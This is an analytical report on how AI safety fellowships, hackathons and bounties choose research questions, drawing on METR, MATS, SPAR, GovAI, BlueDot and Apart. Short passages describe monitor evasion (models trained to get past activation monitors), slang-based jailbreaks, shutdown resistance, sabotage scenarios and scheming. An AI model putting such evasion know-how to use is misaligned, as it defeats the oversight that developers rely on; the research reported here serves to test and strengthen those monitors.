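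Apart also counts fellowships and hiring among the hackathon's results. Ten participants became Apart fellows and started five research projects. Six months later, workshops at the machine learning conference NeurIPS had accepted two of the projects. Apart also reports that an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics joined METR's technical staff largely because of the event. METR had said from the start that it hoped to find promising hires this way, so it may have gained as much from meeting the contributors as from their code.

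METR asked for parts of an instrument, not for answers to a question, and its own staff then used the instrument to answer questions about AI models. Parts are easier to specify and check than answers. The bounty therefore shows that an evaluator can get useful work from strangers in a weekend, but it is weaker evidence that a user can hand over a whole research question and get back an answer it can act on.

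### Tracks with sponsors

Sponsored hackathon tracks leave participants much more freedom. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that took place from 24 to 26 April 2026. Apart organised it with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub.

The organisers first set four tracks, each with a sponsor. CBAI sponsored one on the checks that companies run before they synthesise DNA for a customer. These checks often look for similarity to known pathogens, so they can miss a sequence that AI has designed to work the same way but look different. Equistamp sponsored a track on detecting outbreaks early from public data, and Fourth Eon Bio sponsored one on tools for biosecurity staff, including those at institutions with little money. Sentinel Bio sponsored work on benchtop synthesisers,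 machines that print DNA in the user's own laboratory and have no built-in screening.

The sponsors also supplied mentors and judges. Each team then chose a problem within its track and handed in a short report, with code and data if it had any. More than 40 judges were to score the entries on novelty, impact, rigor and clarity. The organisers set aside $6,000 for prizes and offered the best teams a route into a longer fellowship.

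A sponsor at such an event decides the subject but not much else. Teams had nothing like METR's specification to work from, and a team could score well without producing anything its sponsor had a use for. The sponsor also may not be the one who would use the results. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to adopt a better screening method, and public health agencies would have to act on an outbreak alert, but none of the four sponsors is a synthesis company or a health agency. The most likely users were the maintainers of the Common Mechanism, an open-source screening tool from the biosecurity organisation IBBIS. The organisers invited teams to test the tool and send improvements back to the project. The maintainers would then have to decide whether to accept a particular change, and a weekend's work could plausibly inform that decision.

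Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had no results to report because they wrote before the event, for which they expected more than 100 teams. They based their confidence on a similar hackathon about AI manipulation in January 2026, where over 500 people produced 70 projects and the best teams showed posters at a workshop in Paris. Those posters put the work in front of other researchers, which is only a first step towards finding a user for it.

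The IT firm Version 1 gives a more encouraging account of a hackathon where 150 people worked on problems supplied by the organisations that had them. Judges asked how quickly somebody could pilot an idea, rather than who would want it. Several teams' prototypes later went back to the organisations that had contributed the problems, and some were becoming business cases. The firm was describing its own event, and a business case can still be rejected. Even so, teams had an organisation to take their prototypes to as soon as the hackathon ended, because that organisation had supplied the problem.

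### Officials who bring their own question

The British government has an arrangement in which the user does most of the research. Its policy fellowship pairs a civil servant who has a question with an academic who can help answer it. The Policy Insights Unit's *Policy Fellowships 2026 Q&A pack* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. The official writes a research question and a brief proposal that fit their area of work, and clears the time with their line manager. In 2026, applications closed on 15 July.
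2. Staff at the unit interview the applicants they have shortlisted.
3. Each remaining applicant meets a possible mentor from one of four universities. The academic helps to refine the question and judges whether the project suits their expertise. If no suitable mentor is available, the project doesn't go ahead.
4. From August or September, the official spends at least 80 hours on the work over about six months, meeting the mentor for six to eight hours a month.
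5. The official writes a policy paper, a literature review or something similar, and presents the findings to their own team and the mentor's institution.

Six months is longer than a sprint-scale project, but the 80-hour minimum is only two weeks of full-time work. At six to eight hours a month, mentoring would take 36 to 48 of those hours, leaving little time to collect data. The unit therefore tells applicants to consider what evidence their question requires and whether they can get it in 80 hours.

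The third step would be the easiest for short AI safety projects to copy. An official knows what the department has to decide but may not know which version of the question has an answer. "How should schools use AI?" is too broad for 80 hours of work. The official and an academic who knows the field can narrow it more easily together than either could alone. The academic might point out that there is decent evidence on whether AI feedback improves pupils' essays, and the official can say whether that would help.

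This arrangement also largely solves the problem of getting the answer read, because the official who wanted the answer also wrote it. The official still has to persuade colleagues, but can do so in the right meeting and in the department's own language. A hackathon team would have to send several emails and might still not reach that meeting.

The fellowship has supported only 32 people, in cohorts of three, nine and 20. Past projects have covered green skills and teachers' use of AI tools. The Open Innovation Team's *Policy Fellowships 2025 Q&A pack* (2025), which uses the unit's earlier name, also mentions work on the regulation of AI as an emerging technology. It quotes two former fellows. Georgina Kaye of the Department for Education delivered an internal report that supported the department's policy work. Nikolaos Barkas, at the Department for Business and Trade, studied AI in trade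 advice and credits the project with clearing up misconceptions there. Organisers choose satisfied fellows for a recruitment pack, and even these two don't mention a decision that came out differently, so their accounts fit conceptual use better than instrumental use.

### A precedent from mathematics

Mathematicians have run a similar exchange for much longer. Their week-long study groups began at Oxford in 1968 and later spread as the European Study Groups with Industry. Beforehand, the organisers talk to companies about problems they might bring and whether mathematics could help. On Monday, the companies present their problems, and the mathematicians choose which to work on. Somebody from the company usually stays to answer questions and explain what the equipment really does. The groups present their progress on Friday and write a report afterwards.

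A company's first description of its trouble often differs from the mathematical problem that needs solving. The group discovers this on Tuesday, when it is very useful to have the company's engineer in the room. A hackathon sponsor who gives a talk on Friday evening and returns to judge on Sunday is absent at the equivalent point. The mathematicians can also walk away from a dull or hopeless problem, which puts some pressure on companies and organisers to prepare a good one.

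The study groups have run for more than half a century, so both sides must benefit, but the benefit could be new research for the mathematicians and a chance to recruit for the companies. There seem to be few published evaluations of how the organisers choose problems, or of how often a company changed what it did because of a report. The study groups are therefore better evidence that a week is enough to make progress on someone else's problem than that companies use the results.

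### When users ask for the wrong thing

Users tend to ask about their immediate problems. A lab with a release in March will ask about that release, and it may have nobody responsible for a problem that will matter in three years. A program that took all its questions from users would neglect such problems.

How serious this is depends on whether anyone would read the answer to the neglected question. The careful study in the safeguard example was worth 17 units to a lab that read it in time. If the lab requested the study and has a 75% chance of reading it in time, the study is worth 0.75 × 17, or about 13 units. Suppose an equally good study of a question nobody has asked would bear on a decision with five times the stakes, making it worth 85 units if the decision-maker read it in time. With a 10% chance of that happening, it is worth 8.5 units, less than the requested study. At 15%, the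 two are worth about the same. A neglected question can therefore easily be the better choice, but only if the team has some plan for getting the answer to someone who would use it.

Users can also plan further ahead than the objection assumes. METR asked for tasks whose difficulty wouldn't change over time and wanted the hardest ones first, so a task written in April 2024 could still be useful in a paper the following year. But METR told one prospective contributor that it expected to want more tasks for at least another year or two, and then stopped accepting bounty submissions on 18 November 2024. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason and invites people to build tasks as paid contractors instead. Apparently METR still needed tasks but now preferred to get them another way. Anyone who had spent October learning its task format for the bounty would have had to apply for contract work.

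More worryingly, users may avoid questions with awkward answers. A company that hopes to release a model has little reason to commission a study that might prevent the release. In the policy fellowship, an official needs the line manager's agreement to spend time on the project. The unit requires this so that the official will have enough time, but a manager who dislikes the question could presumably refuse by saying the team is too busy.

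Users can narrow the questions without any bad motive. One commenter on METR's announcement suggested putting an agent in charge of a simulated robot while various people tried to switch it off. METR replied that it wanted to know whether a model could avoid a shutdown when told to, not whether it would try to unprompted. That was reasonable, since the tests were meant to measure ability. But whether models resist shutdown on their own initiative is also an important question, and somebody else would have had to ask it. The organisers of the biosecurity hackathon turned down proposed tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures, because the results might have helped an attacker. They were surely right to keep that work out of an open event, though someone still needs to know which measures fail.

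The best way to keep one partner from steering a research program is to take questions from users whose interests differ. An evaluator or regulator can ask questions that a company would rather avoid. Evaluators aren't fully independent of the companies. METR, for example, relies on them for access to models and credit to run them. But METR and Anthropic would choose different questions, so a program that accepts some from each is harder to steer than one that relies on a single partner.

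Some users ask a question and do nothing with the answer. Some of them have already decided and want support, so the study cannot change their decision. Before accepting a question, a program can ask the user to describe a result that would change its plans. It can also look at how much money or time the user is committing. METR committed about $3,000 for each good ten-hour task, and a British official commits 80 hours of their own time. A sponsor that contributes part of a $6,000 prize fund has risked much less and has less reason to read the entries carefully. These examples don't prove that requests generally lead to use. A trial with congressional offices tests that more directly than any of these programs do.

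### What outsiders can't see

The hardest objection to answer is that a user's most pressing questions often depend on information only the user has. A lab may want to know why its newest model behaved oddly in training, or how much its engineers now rely on AI. A hackathon team doesn't have the records needed to answer these questions and won't get them before the event ends.

Even fellows at a lab may not study the models the lab has to make decisions about. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for computing but expects them to work mainly with outside resources, such as open-source models and the public interfaces available to any customer. This protects the company's secrets and makes it easier for fellows to publish, as over 80% of those in earlier cohorts did. But a finding about an open model may not hold for the model Anthropic is about to release, so staff would have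 to check it again inside the company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, shows the kind of question that is out of reach without a lab's internal data. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Using internal data, it estimated that on well-specified tasks the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A team limited to public models could have plotted test scores against release dates, but would have had little way to tell how much of the work AI had done. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders who want to build on the assessment can't use that evidence.

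Still, the person with the access doesn't have to be the person with the time. Contributors to METR's bounty built tasks on their own computers without needing to see an unreleased model, and METR could run those tasks on whatever models it had permission to test. METR also designed a standard task format, which the UK's AI Safety Institute was using by March 2024, so one team's work could serve more than one organisation with better access than its own. The policy fellowship instead leaves the official in the department, where the documents and colleagues are, and brings in the academic's knowledge of methods.

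A lab could divide up its own questions in the same way. If it wants to know whether a monitor catches sabotage by its newest model, it can ask a short project's team to write the sabotage scenarios and scoring code, try them on an open model, and hand everything over for the lab to run privately. The lab would have to name someone to receive the code and reserve a day to run it, preferably both before the project starts. It should also agree in advance to tell the team, at least roughly, what happened. Otherwise the lab could keep a result it dislikes to itself, and the team may never learn whether its scenarios worked.

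## The case for agendas set by mentors

It takes skill to split a lab's question so that outsiders can finish part of it in ten weeks. Whoever does it has to know which experiments will run on an open model, which ones others have already tried, and what the lab would accept as an answer. Few newcomers know these things, and a lab's safeguards team may not have time to explain them. In most fellowships the mentor does this work, and usually has a large say in choosing the question as well.

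An experienced researcher can also guess whether a result will take two weeks or six months, and often knows the people who would care about it. A published list can pass on some of this knowledge, but a mentor can keep advising the fellow after the work starts, for example on whether to fix or drop a first experiment that fails in week three.

Mentors also supervise better on subjects they know, which matters because they have little time. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. That comes to about 20 hours over a ten-week program in which the fellow works about 400. A mentor who is learning the subject alongside the fellow will spend many of those hours catching up instead of discussing the fellow's results. SPAR applies similar reasoning to its mentors. Professors, postdocs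 and lab staff can propose any project in its focus areas, but junior graduate students and MATS fellows have to propose something close to their existing research.

A dull question wastes the mentor's time as well as the fellow's. In the MATS survey, 95% of mentors said that taking on another fellow would have cut into their own projects. Mentors therefore have a reason to propose questions they want answered, and the result will have at least one informed reader, which a hackathon report may not have.

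The evidence that mentors choose better questions is mostly testimony. One fellow told MATS that the mentor's advice on research directions was consistently good, and that working alone would have produced far less valuable research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a mentor, reported making progress on ideas that had seemed important but that there had been no time to pursue. Both were answering the organiser's survey, and nobody compared the projects with what the same fellows would have done with questions of their own. Some projects can't have gained much from a mentor's knowledge. One fellow's mentor knew the project only at a high level, and another fellow was left mostly alone with an open-ended direction.

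### How much the mentor decides

A question must fit Anthropic's research priorities and be pitched by a mentor before a fellow can choose and shape it. Even so, the subjects vary widely, from interpretability and security to the welfare of AI models. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, according to Anthropic.

MATS leaves the arrangement to each mentor. In its winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors most commonly "shaped" their fellows' research, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. MATS now groups its fellows into streams, each with one or more mentors and a research agenda. The streams that MATS advertised for autumn 2026, together with one from the summer round, show how far apart mentors can be:

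| Stream | What the mentors settle | What the fellow settles |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive cybersecurity tests | The direction of the project | How to carry it out |
| Physical defences against engineered pathogens | A short list of projects | Which one suits best, in discussion with the mentors |
| AI control (summer) | Several proposals | Which one to take, or a different idea to pitch |
| Alignment Research Center | The centre's research goals | The project, jointly with the mentor |
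| AI for biosecurity | Broad themes, and whether a proposal is useful and viable | The project, including ideas the mentor hadn't considered |

The fellow in the first row works on an agenda set entirely by a mentor, while the fellow in the last row chooses almost freely. Both belong to the same program, and any count of its results would include both.

One large stream lets fellows try mentors' projects before choosing. At the start of the summer 2026 program, according to MATS, Anthropic ran a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organisations pitched projects. Fellows then had about a week to try some of them before submitting their preferences. From the second week, the person who had pitched a project became its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones. A week is a lot of a program that lasts about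 twelve, but fellows lose much less time if they discover in week one, rather than week six, that the data for a project doesn't exist.

Neel Nanda's stream in 2023–24 had an even longer trial. Nanda took 30 people into a remote training phase that ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and chose ten of them mainly on how they did in the sprint. The successful pairs continued their sprint projects, so they had already spent two weeks finding out whether the question was workable before the ten weeks began.

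SPAR and AI Safety Camp, a three-month online program, settle on the projects before they recruit the people. In one round, SPAR closed applications for mentors on 30 November and opened them for mentees on 17 December. The conditions for a project are on SPAR's own site:

- It fits into three months of work at 5 to 20 hours a week for each mentee, with a team the mentor is comfortable supervising.
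- It has a clear *theory of change* for reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI, meaning an account of how the work would lead to less risk.
- It concerns technical safety, policy, strategy, security or biosecurity.

A biosecurity project doesn't have to be about AI, as long as it might help against attacks that AI makes easier. SPAR typically turns down laboratory work because everyone works remotely.

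SPAR's first condition makes mentors think about size before anyone joins, which should prevent some of the worst mistakes. The second is weaker than it sounds, because a theory of change can depend on several steps that nobody has agreed to take. "Better tests will help developers train safer models" is a theory of change, but it doesn't identify a developer who is unhappy with its current test and would switch to a better one. A mentor could meet all of SPAR's conditions with a question that has no named user, and perhaps with one that would never change a decision.

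Mentees influence the choice of questions only by deciding where to apply, and they favour some projects much more than others. The most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. This popularity probably has little effect on the questions, because mentors pick the people they want, often for a specific skill such as law or a programming language, and an unpopular project can go ahead once one suitable person has applied.

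At AI Safety Camp, the person who proposes a project also leads the team. The call for project leads allows each applicant two proposals and doesn't require an original idea, as long as the applicant understands the idea and why it's worth pursuing. In an earlier round, AI Safety Camp explained to applicants that the organiser whose ideas were closest to a proposal then helped improve it. Team members could apply only once the plans were ready, and the lead chose the team from those who applied.

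A project lead at AI Safety Camp needs far less experience than a typical MATS mentor. For the 2024 round, the camp asked only for some previous research experience. Leads may not know what other people have tried, so the argument from expert knowledge is weaker here. But the camp covers subjects that established mentors rarely propose. The projects it announced for early 2026 included a YouTube channel about losing control of AI, recruitment for a group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a study of when simple monitors of a model's internal activity fail. Another team planned to simulate a market in permits for large training runs when inspectors can't see everything, and to end with a short checklist for regulators. An official could use the checklist, but the announcement doesn't name any official who had asked for it.

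### Choosing mentors means choosing topics

When mentors set the agenda, a program's biggest decision about research topics is its choice of mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS. They wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to accept 80.

MATS describes its procedure as a "chain of trust", in which the program selects advisors, the advisors select mentors, the mentors select fellows, and the fellows often select the specific projects. It worked like this:

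1. MATS drew up a list of about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30 of them. Twelve were available, from safety nonprofits, labs, policy think tanks and grant-makers.
2. The advisors mostly rated applicants whose field they knew, on a scale from 1 to 10. They could also say how confident they were, how many fellows the applicant should have, and whether they had a conflict of interest. The median applicant had four reviews.
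3. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more. It took some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to counter biases it suspected among its advisors.
4. MATS then divided up the places, using the advisors' recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from staff and former fellows.

It made at least one exception, for a very prominent researcher who came forward after the numbers should have been final. The results by research area were:

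| Area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| AI agency (how AI agents behave and interact) | 15 | 6 | 10 |

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and by far the lowest acceptance rate, 29% compared with 61% for oversight and control. But accepted interpretability mentors averaged more than two and a half fellows each, while governance mentors averaged one and a third. The number of mentors in an area is therefore an unreliable guide to how much work the program will do there.

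The advisors' form had no field for who would use the results. An advisor could mention this in the free-text notes or let it influence the rating, and someone from a grant-maker or a lab might well do so. But the procedure selects for good researchers with promising directions, not for questions that someone needs answered by a particular date. The advisors are also removed from the choice of the final question. In one autumn 2026 stream, on AI systems that scheme against their developers, the mentors set the general direction but warned applicants that the project itself wasn't yet clear.

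When MATS published this account without naming the advisors, one reader objected that statistics about their fields and employers gave outsiders almost nothing to check. MATS later named ten of the twelve. They include Marius Hobbhahn, who compiled the long list of evals projects, and Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who helped write the catalogue of open problems in interpretability. Open-problem lists and mentor-set agendas therefore depend partly on the same people, and a newcomer who finds the same question on a published list and in a mentor's pitch may be counting one opinion twice.

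Competition to mentor has since grown. For summer 2025, 115 people applied, and a little under half were accepted, according to one reader's count of the mentors on the program's website. The summer 2026 round had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, whereas the winter 2024–25 round had about two fellows for every mentor. Many of the 100 mentors supervise jointly, so fellows don't each get their own. But a program with that many mentors can cover more agendas than one with forty.

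### When mentors share the same tastes

In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 52% of the final presentations were about interpretability, and 37% were about mechanistic interpretability in particular. Interpretability filled the first day of a two-day symposium. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, counted 44% of the fellows as working on interpretability.

One reason is that some mentors take many more fellows than others. Nanda's ten made up about a sixth of the 63 fellows in that cohort. Successful mentors also produce new mentors. In a later call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, Nanda counts 50 junior researchers mentored in three years and more than 30 papers supervised at MATS. One of those researchers, Arthur Conmy, went on to lead a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind and now has his own MATS stream. Conmy's stream planned to interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom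 Nanda couldn't take. Schools of research grow this way, and the people in them get better at their methods by sharing them. They also come to share opinions about which questions are interesting, so if one of those opinions is wrong, many fellows will work on the wrong thing.

Rocket and colleagues estimated that MATS had about 60 fellows in a field of about 500 technical researchers. They warned that, at this size, too many mentors with one style could unintentionally steer the whole field. They wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that might still help if some agendas failed, and noted that a mentor's value depends on who else is already in the program.

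An invented example shows why spreading the bets helps. Suppose a program has 60 fellows and two possible agendas. The first has a 30% chance of turning out to be useful and the second a 20% chance. If an agenda is useful, the benefit grows with the square root of the number of fellows working on it, because the first few people take the best projects. The expected benefit is then:

- everyone on the first agenda: 0.3 × √60 = 2.3
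- an even split: 0.3 × √30 + 0.2 × √30 = 2.7
- the best split, about 42 to 18: 0.3 × √42 + 0.2 × √18 = 2.8

Spreading people across agendas gains about a fifth, even though one agenda is clearly more promising. The even split gets most of that gain, so a program can benefit without very accurate ratings. The gain would disappear if an agenda needed nearly all 60 people to produce anything, but that seems unlikely for projects that one to three people can do in ten weeks.

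After that cohort, MATS said it would reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability, increase evaluations, oversight and control, and set up the advisory board. By winter 2024–25, 18 of the 77 fellows (23%) worked on interpretability. The organisers made this change even though would-be mentors still applied in interpretability more than in any other area. They also started before DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from its most ambitious work in 2025. This is reasonable evidence that a program can correct its mentors' shared tastes, though MATS was responding to an imbalance and hadn't predicted DeepMind's change.

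A program can shrink a crowded topic by accepting fewer mentors, but it can expand a neglected one only if it can find more. In the comments on the retrospective, Akash, a reader who works in AI policy, argued that MATS gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance. Akash added that a cohort's interests depended on whom MATS selected, so the program couldn't treat them as a given. Kidd answered that the shortage was of mentors. MATS had approached 25 governance researchers for its next two rounds and received seven expressions of interest, perhaps because other fellowships had already recruited the people available. Governance received 8 of the 77 places in winter 2024–25.

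Projects can still cluster on one topic when mentors set the agendas. Among the papers that MATS lists for the winter 2024–25 cohort, at least six are about whether people can rely on a model's written reasoning or on monitors that read its internal activity. This overlap may be a good use of the fellows, because labs have to decide how far to trust these monitors, and a safeguard should be attacked from several directions. In one of the six papers, Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner trained models to get past monitors of internal activity. The models easily evaded monitors that judged each word fragment separately, but monitors that weighed a whole passage held up. That result could help a developer choose between the two kinds. In another of the papers, models could learn to hide from monitors they had never encountered in training, which suggests that the developer shouldn't rely on either kind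 alone.

### Whether the mentor's question is anyone else's

A mentor may want an answer that nobody else is waiting for. Mentors in the MATS survey most often said they had benefited by helping new researchers, gaining experience as mentors, advancing AI safety in general, and advancing their own projects. These are all good reasons to take a fellow, but work on a question can bring any of these benefits without affecting a decision outside the mentor's own research.

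Many fewer mentors said that MATS had advanced their particular agenda than had expected it to. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors, who had expected more than could be done in ten weeks. If that's right, experienced researchers can misjudge how much a fellow can finish in that time, at least when they first mentor. This counts against one of the main reasons for letting mentors set the agenda.

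A mentor may also be planning for longer than ten weeks. About 75% of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS (2026). A mentor who expects this can sensibly choose a question that the main program will only begin to answer. This may improve the research, but anyone who has to make a decision at the end of the ten weeks will have only a partial result.

Giving fellows a choice of pitches doesn't necessarily bring them closer to users either. Akash suspected that some people work on the same research as labs because they want a job at one. A fellow with twenty pitches could reasonably prefer the mentor most likely to offer a job, whether or not anyone needs the answer. Nanda, replying as a DeepMind employee, thought the interest in labs was reasonable because some alignment research needs direct access to the most advanced models and the labs' alignment teams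 mostly do useful work.

Sometimes the mentor and the user are the same person. MATS has had mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. A METR researcher might, for example, propose a test that METR will run on the next model. The fellow then gets close supervision from someone who knows exactly what form the answer has to take, which METR's bounty could not offer most of its contributors.

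Working at a lab doesn't necessarily make a mentor a user of the result, though. A researcher on a lab's interpretability team doesn't decide which models to release, and may be nearly as far from that decision as a professor is. It helps to ask what the mentor will do with the result. If the mentor's own team will use it to choose a monitor, the mentor is a user. If a colleague has asked for it before a release in March, the colleague is the user and the mentor is passing on the request. If the mentor just expects the lab to find the result interesting, the question is mentor-set, even though the mentor works there.

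Mentors who wouldn't use the research in their own jobs can still choose projects that inform someone else's decision. The MATS stream on physical defences against pathogens aims to inform choices about stockpiling and distributing protective equipment, and its mentors want quick conclusions about which other defences deserve attention. In the winter 2024–25 cohort, three fellows and their co-authors compared the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with what companies already did. For most of the safety and security measures, they found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents. The drafters were still working on the text, so they could have used the comparison to see which measures would be new to the industry. The paper was meant to inform the discussion between regulators and companies, but it is unclear from MATS's summary whether any measure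 changed as a result.

Questions set by mentors are hardest to distinguish from questions set by users at Anthropic, where an outsider usually can't tell whether the safeguards team asked for a fellow's method or a mentor guessed correctly that the team would want it. Other programs should look for users with questions if the team asked, and for mentors with good judgement if the mentor guessed. At SPAR and AI Safety Camp the label "mentor-set" usually fits better, since the person who writes the proposal often doesn't work for anyone who would act on the answer. A fair comparison of mentors and users as sources of questions would have to classify projects one at a time, using a record made at the start of who wanted the answer and why.

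## The case for topics chosen by participants

The best argument for letting participants choose their own topics is probably that they can start from something they know and the organisers don't. When a mentor sets the agenda, a junior person's background affects how they do the work but rarely what the work is about. A nurse or a bank's fraud investigator who joins a project on monitoring AI models will probably spend the ten weeks on that topic. Open-problem lists and mentors' pitches draw partly on the same experts, so a question none of those experts has thought of has to come from somebody else.

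People also tend to work harder on what interests them, which matters when they work mostly alone and see a mentor for an hour or two a week. And choosing problems is a large part of a researcher's job, which people probably can't learn to do without choosing a few themselves, including some bad ones.

A keen, well-informed and original participant can still answer a question that nobody needs answered. Programs that offer free choice therefore give participants some guidance in choosing.

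### How GovAI and BlueDot guide the choice

Fellows in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* spend twelve weeks in London on a topic of their choice, with a supervisor from GovAI's staff or network. They explore the field for the first two weeks, then settle on a research proposal with their supervisor's input. Research managers help them decide what to produce, which could be anything from a journal article to an op-ed. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* follows the same pattern in Washington.

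Two weeks is a sixth of the fellowship, or about £2,000 of each London fellow's £12,000 salary. That is worth spending if it prevents ten weeks of work on a question that somebody has already answered. A supervisor who talks to officials may also know which of the fellow's possible topics a department is about to decide on. But GovAI doesn't require fellows to find a user, and a fellow could finish the two weeks with a better-informed version of the topic they arrived with. GovAI reduces this risk by looking for applicants who can prioritise between research directions and judge which are feasible, or who show signs of learning to, so it partly recruits people who already have the skill that free choice ought to teach.

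GovAI has moved away from free choice in its other track, which is for people who want to work in areas such as communications, operations or policy engagement. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* let fellows choose their own projects, with two weeks to explore and ten to carry them out. Fellows mainly had to explain how the project would help their career. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* instead has fellows work on projects pitched by GovAI or a partner. Partners including the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had already submitted some projects for summer 2026. GovAI gives no reason for the change. One plausible reason is that a fellow can't usefully run an event or build an internal tool unless some organisation wants it, but can write a paper without an organisation asking for it.

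BlueDot's AI alignment course ended with a much shorter project, which lasted four weeks and took participants at least four hours a week. BlueDot encouraged them to devise their own projects, as good practice in deciding which AI safety work to prioritise. It also gave them a long list of ideas to adapt or use as inspiration. In one entry, BlueDot suggested that participants test AI models on a subject they knew unusually well. It warned that this was only a starting point and gave an example of a finished idea, in which someone from financial technology checks whether the open model Llama 2 could help criminals get past the identity and money-laundering checks at British banks. A bank or its regulator could use the answer, and few AI researchers would know what to ask the model.

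Participants brought their first ideas to a meeting where their group helped them pick one and improve it. They then ran quick tests before committing to it. BlueDot accepted almost any legal topic with some connection to AI safety. Even so, some people in earlier rounds had spent most of their project time planning and researching what to do. The better projects tended to come from people who took a concrete, narrow idea and kept revising it.

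BlueDot's newer resources narrow a beginner's choice of project to something close to a list. A guide for software engineers with 20 to 40 hours to spare describes three kinds of project: fixing known problems in a research tool, reproducing a published finding with a small addition, and repairing the code behind a paper so that others can run it. Good research taste takes months to develop, so BlueDot tells engineers not to worry much about novelty and to follow their curiosity. They still choose the tool or paper, though one reader commented that finding a suitable paper could take up a good part of the time. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* now gives people 25 hours, with weekly check-ins where an expert can assess their ideas for extending a paper. The optional reading for BlueDot's *Unit 1*, on picking a project, includes proposals from Redwood Research and the research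 agenda of the AI Security Institute's alignment team.

### An open weekend in 17 cities

The Global South AI Safety Hackathon, which Apart organised with local groups in June 2026, had 17 in-person hubs across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on a question of their choice. AI Safety México, which ran two of the hubs, first mapped existing AI safety work in Mexico and found that most of it concerned security or governance. It then agreed with the organisers of other Latin American hubs on four shared tracks: AI security, technical AI safety, responsible AI and AI governance. These tracks cover most of the field, so they are unlikely to have limited teams' choices much.

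At the Bogotá hub, 33 people turned up on the Friday, most of whom had never done AI safety research. They produced 11 reports, which won 4 of the event's 13 recognitions: two of the six winners' places and two honourable mentions. Apart had reserved three of the winners' places for Latin America, so those two teams were competing only within their region. In the overall ranking, though, six of the hub's 11 reports came in the top fifth of the event's 216 submissions, where chance would put about two.

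Some of the topics support the argument from local knowledge. A winning team in Bogotá built an open dataset of attacks by illegal armed groups in Colombia using modified commercial drones. Another, which received an honourable mention, wrote a test for bias in AI systems used in transitional justice, the legal process that deals with crimes committed during a conflict. A team in Mexico tested whether regional slang could get past a model's safety training. Mentors in London or Berkeley would be unlikely to propose any of these. The other two recognised projects from Bogotá could have come from anywhere. One was about which steps in a model's reasoning produce social bias, and the other was about why models refuse less reliably when they work as agents.

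The Mexican results suggest that free choice doesn't explain Bogotá's success. Teams in Mexico had the same tracks and freedom, and submitted about 19 projects. One placed in the top fifth and four in the top half, compared with about four and nine or ten expected by chance. The two hubs had recruited very differently. In Bogotá, 179 people applied for about 40 places, and each had to name a specific problem and describe a first approach feasible in a weekend. The organisers favoured people who had already engaged with AI safety. AI Safety México aimed at an entry-level audience, and many of its participants arrived expecting to build a product. A practice session on the first day revealed this, and mentors steered them towards research.

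Bogotá's application question would be easy for other organisers to copy. It makes applicants start choosing a topic before the weekend and lets organisers see who can come up with a workable one. The prizes, however, reflect judges' opinions of the reports. Hackathon work does sometimes find users, as a project on models' hidden capabilities seems to have done, but a prize for the drone dataset doesn't show that any Colombian official has used it.

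### An experiment with 939 students

Measuring what free choice adds requires comparing people who chose with similar people who didn't. *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison from a compulsory business course for engineering students at a German university. Over three semesters, 939 students formed 310 teams, nearly all of three people. Each team had 11 weeks to turn a business idea into a pitch deck of up to ten slides, like those founders show to investors.

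The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups, which could choose their idea, their teammates, both or neither. Students who chose their teammates did so in a hallway, where a bell rang every two minutes to make them talk to someone new. Choosing took 13 minutes on average. Teams that chose their idea went through a guided session, and the idea had to solve a problem or add value, reach a market and earn revenue. The remaining teams were randomly given one of 15 ideas, each with a one-page description of a problem and a rough solution. The researchers had tested these ideas beforehand to make sure they were good enough. Neither the students nor the mentors who taught them knew about the experiment.

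Forty entrepreneurs and investors then evaluated the decks without seeing the students' names, and three of them read each deck. They rated novelty, feasibility and market potential, estimated the chance of success and the chance that they would invite the team to a meeting, and divided a hypothetical $1 million among the decks they had read. The table gives each group's difference from the teams that chose neither, in standard deviations for the overall scores and in percentage points for the estimates of success.

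| What the team chose | Overall score, adjusted | Overall score, simple average | Evaluators' estimate of success | Team's own estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea only | +0.40 | +0.27 | +9.4 | −1.2 |
| Teammates only | +0.20 | +0.05 | +4.5 | −6.6 |
| Both | +0.10 | +0.10 | +2.1 | +13.8 |

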